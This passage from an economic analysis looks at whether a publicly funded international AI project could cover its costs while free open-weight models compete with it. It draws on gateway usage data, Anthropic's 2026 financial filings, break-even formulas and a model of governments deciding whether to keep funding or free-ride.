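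Customers can switch to a cheaper model without leaving their provider if the provider sells one. OpenAI's very cheap model, GPT-5-Nano, accounted for 85% of the volume that OpenAI gained on the gateway in July. Anthropic's cheapest model cost about two thirds of the gateway's average price per token, compared with a sixth for GPT-5-Nano and a sixteenth for DeepSeek's V4 Flash. Customers who wanted to cut their costs sharply could stay with OpenAI but had to leave Anthropic. A joint project that sold only a flagship model would have the same problem as Anthropic, and it would start without Anthropic's reputation.

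Consumer products moved to cheaper models first. In July, Google's share of the text in personal-assistant apps more than halved, while DeepSeek's more than tripled. In coding, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the text, but Anthropic still collected more than four fifths of the money. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* lists routine coding, summaries, data extraction and customer service as work that cheaper systems can do. It quotes an AI investor who expects open models eventually to handle 95% of companies' queries.

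Customers also quickly drop one frontier model for another. Use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of its launch, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models*, and Clubic reports that three quarters of the teams using it at its peak move to another model within a month. Six in ten switch to a different developer. Even if the joint project's best model stayed ahead of every open model for seven to ten months, many of these customers would leave it sooner for a newer closed model.

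Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models handled 80% of the tokens on the OpenRouter marketplace and took more than 95% of the revenue, at about six times the price of open models. Some customers paid more for a closed model that scored worse on benchmarks than an available open one. Moving that work to the better open models would have saved $104–146 million in 2025, or 57–80% of the platform's revenue.

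Nagle and Yue scaled this up to $24.8 billion a year for the whole market, a large extrapolation from a sample of just under 1% of it. They suggest switching costs, trust in familiar brands or aversion to foreign models might explain why customers paid more, but they couldn't separate these causes. Some customers were probably right to pay more, since open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones.

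The barriers to switching have since weakened a lot. By autumn 2026, open models handled about 60% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens and accounted for 26% of spending, according to OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, citing data from Peter Walker, OpenRouter's head of insights. Chinese developers' models processed about two thirds of the open-model tokens, so aversion to foreign models can't be a strong barrier among these users.

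The Journal reports that Detail, a startup that finds software bugs, moved 90% of its workload from Claude and Google's Gemini to custom models and Z.ai's GLM. Lindy spent two months testing DeepSeek with tools it built itself. It found DeepSeek as good as Sonnet at its assistant's tasks and saved millions of dollars, but its programmers still use a more advanced Anthropic model. Both are small companies full of engineers. Two other firms in the report, Factory and Lovelace AI, sell tools for cutting AI costs, so they benefit from talk of a price war.

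### Why most of the text brings in so little of the money

Open models can take most of the text and little of the money because closed tokens cost much more. If open models handle a share *t* of the tokens, and a closed token costs *r* times as much on average, the open models' share of spending is

*t* / (*t* + *r*(1 − *t*))

In August, Vaughan-Nichols put the price of closed models at about 7.8 times that of open models (*r*). At that ratio, open models that process 56% of the text (*t*) receive 14% of the spending, and they would have to process about 89% to receive half.

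The ratio partly reflects list prices and partly reflects customers sending long, simple jobs to cheap models while keeping difficult ones for expensive models. Vercel (2026) reported that in May, DeepSeek rose from under 1% of Vercel's tokens to 17% while its share of spending stayed near 1%. In July, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which cost more than 11 times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, accounted for all of the growth in open models' share of spending. They handle long tasks that customers used to give to closed models. These expensive open models are a more serious threat to a joint project than DeepSeek's cheap ones because they compete for work that people pay well for.

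Open models can also cost a seller money without taking any work from it. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that they don't need market share to set the price. In the worked example, if Anthropic cut its price to 69 cents, it would keep all 100 tasks and the gateway would record no switching.

### What the gateways leave out

Gateway customers are unusually free to leave. According to Clubic, easy switching is the main attraction of Vercel's product, so frequent switching there is unsurprising. Sacra's *AI Gateway Market Splits Into Three* describes OpenRouter as the choice of developers who want the cheapest useful model from a wide selection, and Vercel's gateway as the choice of teams that already build on its platform. Large companies that want to control the gateway themselves tend to choose Kong. Many large companies use Claude as their standard for code and long documents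 and send simpler requests elsewhere, according to Sacra's *Anthropic Leads Multi-Model Enterprise Stacks*.

The venture capital firm a16z found that 78% of the technology chiefs it surveyed at large companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Ramp, which handles corporate spending, found in September that only 3.6% of its business customers used open-source or Chinese models. Frontier models' share of usage still fell, from about 53% in early August to 45% in September, as companies set defaults that steered staff towards mid-priced models from the same developers. Ramp may miss companies that get open models through a cloud provider, but its figures suggest that a fairly small number of heavy users produce most of the open-model traffic.

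Gateway data undercounts the use of both closed and open-weight models. It leaves out ChatGPT subscriptions and contracts signed directly with OpenAI and Anthropic. It also leaves out open-weight models that organisations run on their own machines, which is the use that matters most to anyone worried about depending on foreign suppliers.

### Who would buy from a joint project?

According to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. Most of these businesses are venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service's share grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, but Ramp thinks cheaper and faster models will suit that work.

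A joint project could try to win over those engineers, who already have several good suppliers. Governments would more likely expect it to serve their own public services, industries and researchers. The ratings below are judgements, because the data on switching provide little evidence about these buyers.

| Buyer | Importance of price | Wish for local control | Worry about foreign models | Need for the best model |
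|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments, routine work | Medium | High | High | Low |
| Governments, defence and intelligence | Low | Very high | Very high | High |
| Regulated industries | Medium | High for some data | Medium | High where errors are costly |
| Scientists | High | High | Low to medium | High in some fields |
| Other firms in member states | High | Low | Varies | Low outside engineering |

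**Governments.** Most public-sector work consists of letters, translations, summaries and document searches, and near-frontier models can do nearly all of it. A ministry that runs an open model itself keeps citizens' data on its own machines. Running the model locally doesn't reveal how the developer trained it to behave, so some governments will refuse Chinese models even then. Those governments now have other choices, such as Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta published in October. Meta calls it the most capable American open-weight model so far, and Patience reports that it runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers.

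Defence and intelligence agencies have better reasons to pay for frontier models. A lag of six or seven months in cyber capabilities matters when an opponent may have the newest model. But these agencies would hesitate to send secret work through a joint project's system, which other governments would share. A large power would probably prefer a supplier under its own control.

**Regulated industries.** Banks, hospitals and law firms face costly errors, and checking their work often takes an expert. The routing formula favours the better model when checking costs are high. Customers with confidential data don't always need to run a model themselves. OnlyCFO reports that models handling 93% of the tokens on OpenRouter are available through services that keep no customer data. A hospital may still need to keep patient records on site, and Banyan Hill singles out health research as a field where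 this need makes open models especially valuable.

The project's main competitors here would be other closed models. Interconnects describes the leading companies' models moving into specialised work behind expensive gatekeepers, such as the American legal and healthcare systems. A public project might win a regulator's trust more easily, particularly at home, but it would still have to build the same specialised products.

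University scientists usually have small budgets but can often get computing time on public machines, which suits open weights. They also have a reason to prefer a fixed model that they can keep, because colleagues can repeat an experiment only if the same model is still available, and a company can retire a closed model at any time. Some researchers want to examine or alter a model's internal workings, which requires the weights. For problems at the edge of what any model can do, a scientist may still gladly pay for the best one for a few weeks. That demand is valuable but irregular, and it goes to whichever developer is ahead at the time.

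**Other firms in member states.** The median company in Ramp's data spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, so it has little reason to run its own models or even compare suppliers closely. Many such firms will get AI inside software they already buy, and the software company, which has much more money at stake, will pick the model. Ordinary firms could therefore be the quickest to leave, without deciding to do so themselves.

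The software companies have cheaper options for much of the work they sell. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that DevRev, which makes customer-support software, found almost the same accuracy from open and frontier models on its own benchmark of business tasks. DevRev's chief executive was talking about customer and employee self-service, which is simpler than much professional work. Gillin also reports that companies are matching models to tasks rather than abandoning frontier models.

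### Do buyers who care about sovereignty want to hold the weights?

Sovereignty here means not depending on a foreign company or government for something important. Buyers who care most about it seem most likely to want weights they can keep, since nobody can withdraw a model that is already on their machines. Armilla's *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, written by the head of an AI insurance business, calls this an "exit right".

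Governments that depend on a US company's model risk losing access to it. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and a US export-control order on 12 June led it to suspend access until 1 July. A foreign ministry that had built a service on Fable 5 would have had to replace the model immediately. Governments have also shown some willingness to build on downloaded weights, even Chinese ones, such as the DeepSeek and Qwen weights used for Japanese and Singaporean models.

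The switching data offer weaker support. If fear of losing access had driven customers to open models, those models' share should have jumped after the order. But DeepSeek's leap on Vercel's gateway came in May, before the order, and it gained only about six more percentage points in June. When Fable 5 returned, its daily volume recovered almost exactly to its earlier level. Nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it, so some early users may have left for good, though the model had only been out for four days before the suspension. Price explains the overall pattern better. Most customers on these gateways rent open models from a host instead of holding the weights themselves, and American companies serve 44% of the text that OpenRouter sends to Chinese-built models. Developers of web applications aren't ministries, so this is a weak test, but the rise of open models on gateways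 can't count as evidence of a demand for sovereignty.

Holding the weights lets a buyer keep its service running and its data at home, but a government that wants the next version still depends on the developer to release it openly. For Chinese models, that may depend in turn on export licences and state support, and *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* argues that outsiders probably can't work out how much support the Chinese companies receive. A tax office may be content with the same model for three years, but an intelligence agency that fears falling behind its rivals won't be.

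The claim therefore seems right for routine government work and for hospitals that can't let records leave, and wrong for defence. It is least certain for governments that distrust both Chinese and American developers. They might value a joint project, but a share in one doesn't guarantee control. Washington would largely control Forethought's project, so a Dutch ministry that bought access would still depend on the Americans. The European laboratory would protect such governments better because the United States isn't a member.

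A project could also let member governments run its models on their own machines, which is the access that customers concerned about sovereignty want most. But each copy would give thieves another place to steal the weights from, so a project as focused on security as Forethought's would probably be reluctant to allow it.

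## Could sales cover the cost of staying at the frontier?

A company that leads for most of the year can come close to covering its costs from sales, as Anthropic now does. A joint project that led for only four months a year would have to sell at about Anthropic's current pace during those months. The cost of staying at the frontier has also risen since European planners drew up their budget.

### How a free model caps the price

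The most a customer will pay for a better model is the price of the best substitute, *p*, plus whatever the better answers are worth to that customer, *v*:

price ceiling = *p* + *v*

Suppose an insurer can use an open-weight model to check claims for 10 cents each. The project's model gets two more claims in every hundred right, and each mistake costs the insurer $20. The better model then saves an average of 40 cents a claim, so the project can charge up to 50 cents. Once an open-weight model is equally accurate, that saving, *v*, is zero and the ceiling drops to 10 cents. This happens even if the insurer never switches, as long as it could switch when the contract comes up for renewal. If the project matches the lower price, it keeps the customer but loses four fifths of the income.

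Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, compares this with the theory of contestable markets, in which even a monopolist keeps prices down if a competitor could enter cheaply. He concedes that the comparison is loose, because the theory assumes that entrants risk almost no money they can't get back, while training a frontier model takes a large investment that can't be recovered. But a hosting company doesn't need to train a model. As the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* points out, it can start selling access to published weights with servers it already owns. According to Alderson, hosts generally charge less than a tenth of the per-token price of frontier models.

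Competition from closed models also lowers the limit on what a frontier developer can charge. *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (ifeng Tech, 2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the performance of OpenAI's o3 at a quarter of the price in June 2025, and that OpenAI promptly cut o3's price by 80%. The limit can also rise. The same article reports that Z.ai raised its prices by 67–100% with GLM-5 in February 2026, and that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the same as the standard price of Anthropic's Sonnet.

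By October, cheap closed models may have been setting the price ceiling for most work. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) compared models by ability and cost per task, and found that an open-weight model was the best buy at only 3% of budgets, down from 41% in June. Village is a software company and used its own index, so another ranking might give a different share.

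In their May 2026 essay *Three theses on AI value capture*, on the Silicon Continent site, Garicano and Saa-Requejo built a wider argument on this ceiling. They noted that the most used Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, cost $1.15 per million tokens written, against $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. They argued that AI companies have customers who can switch by changing a setting, and suppliers, such as the chip companies Nvidia and TSMC, that face little competition. Competition keeps the price of AI far below what customers might be willing to pay, so customers keep most of the new value. Much of what the AI companies do collect goes to their suppliers.

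They also think *v* is small for most buyers. A tax authority could use a better model to find more suspicious returns, but officials would still have to justify each decision in law and defend it on appeal. That work takes up most of their effort, and a newer model does little to reduce it.

The leader also cannot stop spending and enjoy its profits. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an Epoch AI estimate that frontier training costs have multiplied by about 2.4 every year since 2016, and they expect rivals to catch any company that slows down. They offer a warning in EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, put its scanner revenue back into staying ahead, and needed a rescue by 1980.

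### What Anthropic earns and spends

Anthropic's accounts are the best available test of this argument. On 26 October 2026 the company published its prospectus, which investors receive before a company sells shares to the public (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). It added third-quarter results on 2 November.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow", as AFP reported in TechCentral.ie. That would be commoditization, but the warning is weak evidence because companies list every risk they can think of. Risk factors fill 94 of the prospectus's 335 pages (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*). The financial figures below are more useful. They come mainly from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and from the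 nine-month totals in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The first-quarter figures and the quarterly compute costs are calculated from published totals and ratios.

| 2026, $ billion | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 72% | 48% | 58% |
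| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the dollar increase fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. The much larger net loss, $104 billion over nine months, is mostly an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and the value of that debt rose with the company's valuation.

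Anthropic's margins are much higher than a commodity seller's. It kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). After marketing costs and fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude, it kept 66 cents. Garicano and Saa-Requejo had acknowledged that AI companies might sell enormous volumes and still see their margins squeezed. That hadn't happened to Anthropic by June, and it beat the second-quarter forecast they quoted, which was $10.9 billion in revenue and a $559 million operating profit.

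A shortage may be keeping those margins high. Anthropic says that demand has consistently exceeded its available computing power, which gives it little reason to cut prices, but it has started to cut them anyway. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. That is only about 3% of what revenue would otherwise have been, but Anthropic didn't lower the price of Opus by 20% until September, so most of that cut's effect on revenue will come in the fourth quarter.

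Lower prices don't have to mean lower margins. Anthropic says that its Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, through a lower price and improved efficiency, and that it preserved its margins. A seller can keep its margins as long as its own costs fall as fast as the price ceiling. According to the AFP report, Morningstar, an investment research company, estimates that the price of a fixed amount of AI work at a fixed quality has fallen by 97% since the end of 2024, so the project would have to cut its costs a great deal.

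Anthropic's third-quarter loss came from costs. The company spent $5.0 billion on computing power rented at short notice, which is much more expensive than capacity booked years ahead, and took a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. A supplier shortage raised Anthropic's costs, as Garicano and Saa-Requejo would expect, but the company remains close to break-even.

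The point about reinvestment holds up well. Tom's Hardware estimates that of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half, at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and running Claude internally, compared with $2.38 billion on serving customers. In one recent quarter, over 80% of its revenue came from models less than six months old. Some of that came from existing customers switching to newer versions, but it still means that very little of Anthropic's income comes from work it finished a year ago.

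Muppidi and Hirsch note that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract, so they could leave. Five customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the nine months to September. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* reports that among 120,000 companies using both OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools through OpenRouter, Anthropic's share of the spending fell from three quarters to about half between January and September.

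Anthropic's bills are largely fixed. AFP counted at least $417 billion of commitments to rent chips and servers. In the November amendment, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, a wider count that includes deals it signed after September. It can leave some of these contracts early, including a deal with SpaceX that it can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. But it owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate ($68 billion).

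Investors are covering the gap. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its November share sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A private sale to six technology companies brought the total raised to $107.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic may not receive all of that money, because the original prospectus allowed existing shareholders to sell some of their own shares in the offering.

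These investors are betting that the leaders will escape commoditization. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* (2026) argues that they can, because sales are now growing faster than research costs, usage data improves the leaders' products, and scale and accumulated know-how lower their costs. To support the first claim, it states that Anthropic made an operating profit in both of the first two quarters, but the company's accounts show a loss of about $1.7 billion in the first. The claim that sales are outgrowing research costs is still reasonable, since Anthropic's spending on computing fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). But a new project would start with no usage data, no scale and little know-how, so if Morningstar is right about why Anthropic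 can make money, the project would find it harder to do so.

### The break-even condition

How much would a joint project have to sell? Let *D* be its development cost per year, *m* its gross margin during its lead and *s* the share of the year in which it leads. If it sells at an annual rate of *R* while it leads, its sales for the year are *R* × *s*, and *m* × *R* × *s* is left after paying to run the model for customers. Setting that equal to *D* gives

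*R* = *D* / (*m* × *s*)

The Centre for Future Generations budgets €30–35 billion over three years, which puts *D* at €10–11.7 billion a year. At an assumed margin of 50%, the project has to sell €20–23 billion a year if its lead never lapses (*s* = 1). If it leads for four months a year (*s* = 1/3), the sales it needs, *R*, rise to €60–70 billion a year.

The project needs the same total revenue for the year in both cases, €20–23 billion, because *R* × *s* always equals *D*/*m*. With a four-month lead, it has to collect all of that in four months. Ignoring the exchange rate, it would need to sell about as fast as Anthropic did in the third quarter, and faster than OpenAI, whose annualised revenue was, according to Patience, nearer $50 billion than the widely reported $70 billion.

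The value of *s* depends on how long each lead lasts and how often the project releases a model. With an eight-month lead and one release a year, *s* is two thirds and *R* is €30–35 billion. Two releases a year would keep the project continuously in the lead, but would probably raise *D*. Closed rivals can also take customers while the project still leads every open model. On LMArena, where people vote on models' answers, the top place changed hands 21 times in 39 months, and no model held it for longer than five months, according to ifeng Tech. The top scores are very close, so a seller loses less by ranking second than this turnover suggests, but a project that relied on being the best would rarely have more than a few months of peak demand.

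The formula leaves out sales after the lead ends. Let *t* be those later sales as a fraction of the sales made during the lead, and *m′* the margin on them:

*R* = *D* / (*s* × (*m* + *t* × *m′*))

Sales made after a lead ends would contribute little to the next model, even if the old one kept many users. Less than 20% of Anthropic's revenue came from models older than its six-month cut-off, so if that cut-off stands in for the end of a lead, *t* is at most a quarter. Commoditized sales earn little. If *m′* is 10%, *R* in the four-month case falls only slightly, from €60–70 billion to €57–67 billion. Even if later sales matched those made during the lead, *R* would still be €50–58 billion.

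### The same sum with 2026 costs

Anthropic's accounts provide a more recent figure for *D*. The company spent $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half, a yearly rate of $11.9 billion. Its total computing bill in the third quarter was $9.9 billion. If two thirds of that went to development, as in the first half, the yearly rate had reached about $26 billion. This is a guess, because Anthropic doesn't disclose the split, and much of the expensive short-term capacity may have gone to serving customers. Both figures exclude researchers' salaries, which the European estimate includes.

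The table gives the annual rate of sales needed during the lead, at a margin of 50%.

| Development cost per year | Leads all year | Leads eight months | Leads four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| European estimate, €10–11.7 billion | €20–23 billion | €30–35 billion | €60–70 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026, $11.9 billion | $24 billion | $36 billion | $71 billion |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026, about $26 billion | $52 billion | $78 billion | $156 billion |

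A 50% margin is cautious by Anthropic's standards. At 66%, Anthropic's margin after partner fees and marketing, every figure in the table falls by about a quarter. A project that led all year at third-quarter costs would then need about $39 billion in sales, well below Anthropic's actual $68 billion, which is why Anthropic can nearly cover its costs. With a four-month lead, the project would need $118 billion, about as much as Anthropic and OpenAI were selling together.

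The European planners' budget of €10–11.7 billion a year is close to what Anthropic was spending on development computing in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of $11.9 billion. By the third quarter, the budget was perhaps less than half of Anthropic's spending rate. A government budget fixed for three years would fall further behind each year. If development costs grew 2.4 times a year, Epoch AI's estimate for training runs, $26 billion would become $62 billion by autumn 2027. Even a project that led all year at a 66% margin would then need about $95 billion in sales to cover that cost.

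A reader who identifies as a co-author of the European plan, *Building CERN for AI*, commented under the Silicon Continent essay that they had “definitely moved away” from a publicly funded effort to compete directly with the leading companies. The reader is also sceptical of strategies that rely on open models, because Chinese models seem to be falling further behind.

If Forethought's project paid for a $1 trillion training run in a single year, it would need about $1.5 trillion of sales at a 66% margin, even if it never lost its lead. That is 22 times Anthropic's third-quarter rate. Customers might spend that much on an AI that can do nearly any job. They are much less likely to if the project withholds its best models for safety reasons, or if AI turns out to be about as important as electricity and arrives as gradually.

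### What would be different for a public body

Governments usually borrow at lower rates than AI companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade and that its junior debt trades at around 8.5%. Suppose the European laboratory borrowed €35 billion and repaid it in equal yearly instalments over four years, the average life of its chips. At 8.5% it would pay €10.7 billion a year. At a government rate of, say, 3%, it would pay €9.4 billion, or 12% less. The saving is modest because the chips wear out quickly, so the loan is short and most of each instalment repays principal. If the alternative were raising the money from shareholders who wanted a 20% return, government borrowing would save about 30%. That would help, but losing even half of an eight-month lead would cost the project far more.

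The break-even sum already assumes that the project makes no profit, so a public body's willingness to forgo profit doesn't reduce it further. Its rivals aren't taking out much profit either. Anthropic reinvests its income in new models and has investors willing to fund more, which leaves a non-profit competitor little room to undercut it.

**Weaker products.** The formula works only for a project that leads at some point. If it never leads, *s* is zero and it can make no sales at the higher margin, so it would have to cover its costs from sales at the ceiling. At a 10% margin, the European laboratory would need €100–117 billion of those sales a year. Garicano and Saa-Requejo observed in May that even Meta and xAI, with almost unlimited resources, were struggling to keep up. According to Patience, Meta reached the frontier for the first time in October, with Muse Wonder, but makes no money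 directly from the model because it has no cloud business or enterprise sales force to sell it through. Anthropic gives up about 19 cents of each dollar to resellers and marketing, and a new project might have to give up more.

Whether sales could cover the costs also depends on what the project sells. Interconnects' *open and closed models are on different* (2026) identifies coding agents as the first large market where customers keep paying a substantial premium for a better model. It predicts that API sales will decline over the next five to ten years, as leading companies keep their best models off APIs to prevent distillation and save capacity for higher-margin products. The projects planned by Forethought and by Tan and colleagues would both sell through an API. To earn margins like Anthropic's, they would probably have to build finished products too.

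A public body might be able to sell trust, which doesn't depend on being ahead. The Centre for Future Generations expects European hospitals and manufacturers to want systems they can trust, and cites a Deloitte finding that organisations which see AI results as reliable are 24% more likely to adopt AI. Trust is part of *v* in the ceiling formula, and an open model with a better score doesn't remove it. But the finding is about adopting AI at all, so it doesn't show how much more organisations would pay for a European model, and a premium of a few per cent wouldn't close a gap this large.

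Slow decisions by member governments would shorten the project's lead, because open-weight developers keep working while a finished model waits for approval. If the project would have led for eight months but its members take four months to agree on a release, the lead halves and the sales rate it needs doubles from €30–35 billion to €60–70 billion. The Centre for Future Generations sees this danger and wants the laboratory to run like a technology start-up. It chose the legal form partly to avoid the hiring restrictions that have hampered other European institutions.

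Buying computing capacity late would also be expensive. Anthropic attributes much of its improvement since 2025 to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and its third-quarter loss to capacity it had to rent at short notice. Governments can make long commitments, but a project that had to ask its members for money every year could routinely pay short-notice prices.

A public body's biggest advantage is that it doesn't have to break even. If members paid a share *g* of the development cost, sales would have to cover only the rest, and *R* would fall to (1 − *g*) × *D* / (*m* × *s*). If governments paid three quarters of the European budget and the lead lasted four months, *R* would drop from €60–70 billion to €15–17.5 billion. Sales over the whole year would be €5–6 billion, less than a tenth of Anthropic's current rate, and a project with loyal public customers might manage that. The members'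 share would be €7.5–8.8 billion every year, and it would grow with the cost of staying at the frontier.

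## Would governments keep paying if good models were free?

Free near-frontier models weaken, but don't eliminate, a government's case for funding a joint project. They meet most of the government's need for capable AI and part of its wish for independence, but do little for safety, AI development jobs or influence over the technology. In 2026 the United States and China gave Europeans reason to doubt that foreign models would stay available, which made paying for a home-grown one more attractive. European spending so far doesn't show which effect is stronger.

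### What a download can replace

Access to capable models is the most obvious reason for a government to join, but near-frontier models can already do nearly all routine public work. It is less clear how much the last few months of progress are worth. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think they are worth little to most organisations. They point out that the United States began spending $27 billion in 2009 to digitise hospital records, and that more than a decade later doctors spend about half their day filling them in. Hospitals had the technology but hadn't reorganised their work around it.

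Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, published in June 2026, argues instead that slightly better performance can bring an enormous gain in lawsuits, trading and competition between firms. It also reports that, after trying Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 became painful to use even on tasks where it had seemed helpful. Few ministries compete in the way those firms do. Armies and intelligence agencies do, but they are the buyers least likely to trust a shared system.

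Independence from foreign suppliers is harder to judge because it involves both capability and choice. Kaufmann (2026), in *Europe races to close AI gap with the US*, quotes the head of Bitkom, a German industry association, who calls a country digitally sovereign if it has substantial capabilities in key technologies and can decide for itself where to get the rest. A free model gives a government more choice but little capability. Baker (2026), in *Europe and Open Source AI*, writes that adopters who can't take part in the developer's work don't learn how it made the model, gain experience of building one, or acquire the ability to steer or replace it. Baker, a co-founder of Mozilla, recommends that adopters prepare an exit plan. A joint project could provide the missing capability, but only to governments with a real say in running it.

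Free models provide none of the safety that governments might want from the project, and may reduce it. Nobody can recall published weights, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* reports that thousands of versions with their safeguards removed are already in circulation. A government that wants a careful developer to reach the most powerful AI first still has that reason to pay, even when DeepSeek's models are free. But its money may buy less safety, because the project controls only its own models.

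Downloading a model creates few jobs at home beyond running and adapting it. In the autumn of 2024, Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, raised the prospect of a multi-trillion-euro market share for the EU and dividends for the project's members. Those dividends depend on profits that the project probably wouldn't make. Construction contracts and engineering jobs are a safer return, but a government can also get them by building a data centre for open models. In Forethought's project, only the founders would host data centres, and half would be in the United States.

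Of governments' reasons to keep paying, influence is the one that open models weaken least. A government can alter its own copy of an open model but has no say over the next version. Members of Forethought's project would vote on how its models behave, whether to release their weights and how to deploy them. These decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders, so any four founders could block them. But the United States could settle most other matters alone, and the other eight founders would average less than 2% of the equity each.

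The project's voting rules could also affect how much members use its models. Intelsat's members had votes in proportion to their use of its satellites, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. Under the same rule, a government whose ministries switched to open models would lose votes in the joint project. The rule would discourage switching but also give the most power to the heaviest user.

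### Leaving and still benefiting

*Free-riding* means enjoying a shared benefit without paying for it. A philosopher writing in Gizmodo in 2023 described the kind of problem that causes it, in which the whole group gains if everyone acts but each member gains by not acting. Safety is especially open to free-riding because a project that prevents an AI disaster also protects countries that never paid. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) ask how far the idea of a public good, a benefit that nobody can be shut out of, applies to advanced AI.

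A member that considers only its own interests will stay if

(*A* − *O*) + *I* + *q* × *S* > *c*

where *A* is what the project's model is worth to it, *O* what the best free model is worth, *I* the value of influence and contracts, *S* the value of the safety the project provides, *q* the share of that safety lost if this member leaves, and *c* its contribution.

Suppose ten governments share a bill of €8 billion a year, about the members' share in the European example above. Each pays €800 million and values the project's safety work at €3 billion. If one leaves, the project loses a tenth of that work. The other figures below are also invented.

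| One member, € million a year | No good free model | Free near-frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the project's model (*A* − *O*) | 700 | 100 |
| Influence and contracts (*I*) | 200 | 200 |
| Safety lost by leaving (*q* × *S*) | 300 | 300 |
| Total given up by leaving | 1,200 | 600 |
| Contribution saved (*c*) | 800 | 800 |
| Better choice for this member | Stay | Leave |

The free model changes only one line, but that makes leaving worthwhile. The member gains €200 million by leaving, while the other nine together lose €2.7 billion worth of safety. If those nine made up the missing money instead, each would pay €889 million and have more reason to leave too. If everyone left, each government would save €800 million but lose €3.3 billion in benefits.

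A member whose departure would end the project would lose the full €3 billion of safety by leaving, so it would stay. The United States, which would put up 52% of the money in Forethought's design, is probably in that position. A small member's departure wouldn't end the project, so free models are more likely to drive away minor contributors than the main one.

Forethought's design makes leaving fairly comfortable. Countries in good standing would get cheap API access, trade in AI products and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share a reserved portion of the equity, with half split equally (about 0.03% each if 190 countries qualified) and half split by population. Forethought wants outsiders to benefit so that they have less reason to steal the weights or race the project. But a member could also leave to save money and still get these benefits,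 giving up mainly its votes, most of its profits and its privileged access to chips.

A government that has already bought shares can get money back only if someone else wants to buy them, so it is more likely to free-ride by declining to buy the next batch.

A project that published its weights would be even easier to free-ride on, since anyone could download them. According to Garicano and Saa-Requejo, the Centre for Future Generations' laboratory would begin with open weights and close its models as they became more capable. Their own proposal, a model that middle powers would fund together, would stay open by default. Non-members would get the same model as the governments that paid for it, so contributors would need another reason to pay, such as the assurance that the model exists.

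### Build at the frontier or adapt open models?

Europeans have argued over these choices since at least 2024, and both sides have shifted. Reddel and Pataki wanted the EU to build trustworthy frontier models because AI was becoming indispensable to its economy, security and democracy. They warned that catching up would cost more each year Europe waited. The cost has since risen, and that is now also an argument against trying to catch up.

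Letters from Prometheus' *Mistral AI is Europe's Last Chance* makes a technical case for building, arguing that it is naive to expect specialised applications to compete with systems that use 10 or 100 times more computing power. On that view, Europe can't make up for a weaker general model by adapting it to particular industries.

In July 2025, Silicon Continent's *The smart second mover*, by Garicano and Saa-Requejo, argued on economic grounds that governments should stop chasing the frontier, subsidise the use of AI, and make suppliers adopt common standards so that customers could switch easily. It compared Europe with nineteenth-century America and Germany, which didn't invent the technologies of the industrial revolution but had the scale to apply them. Silicon Continent's *The Smart Second Mover, Part II* added that governments could direct their own spending on defence, health and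 education towards firms that turn general AI into products for particular sectors.

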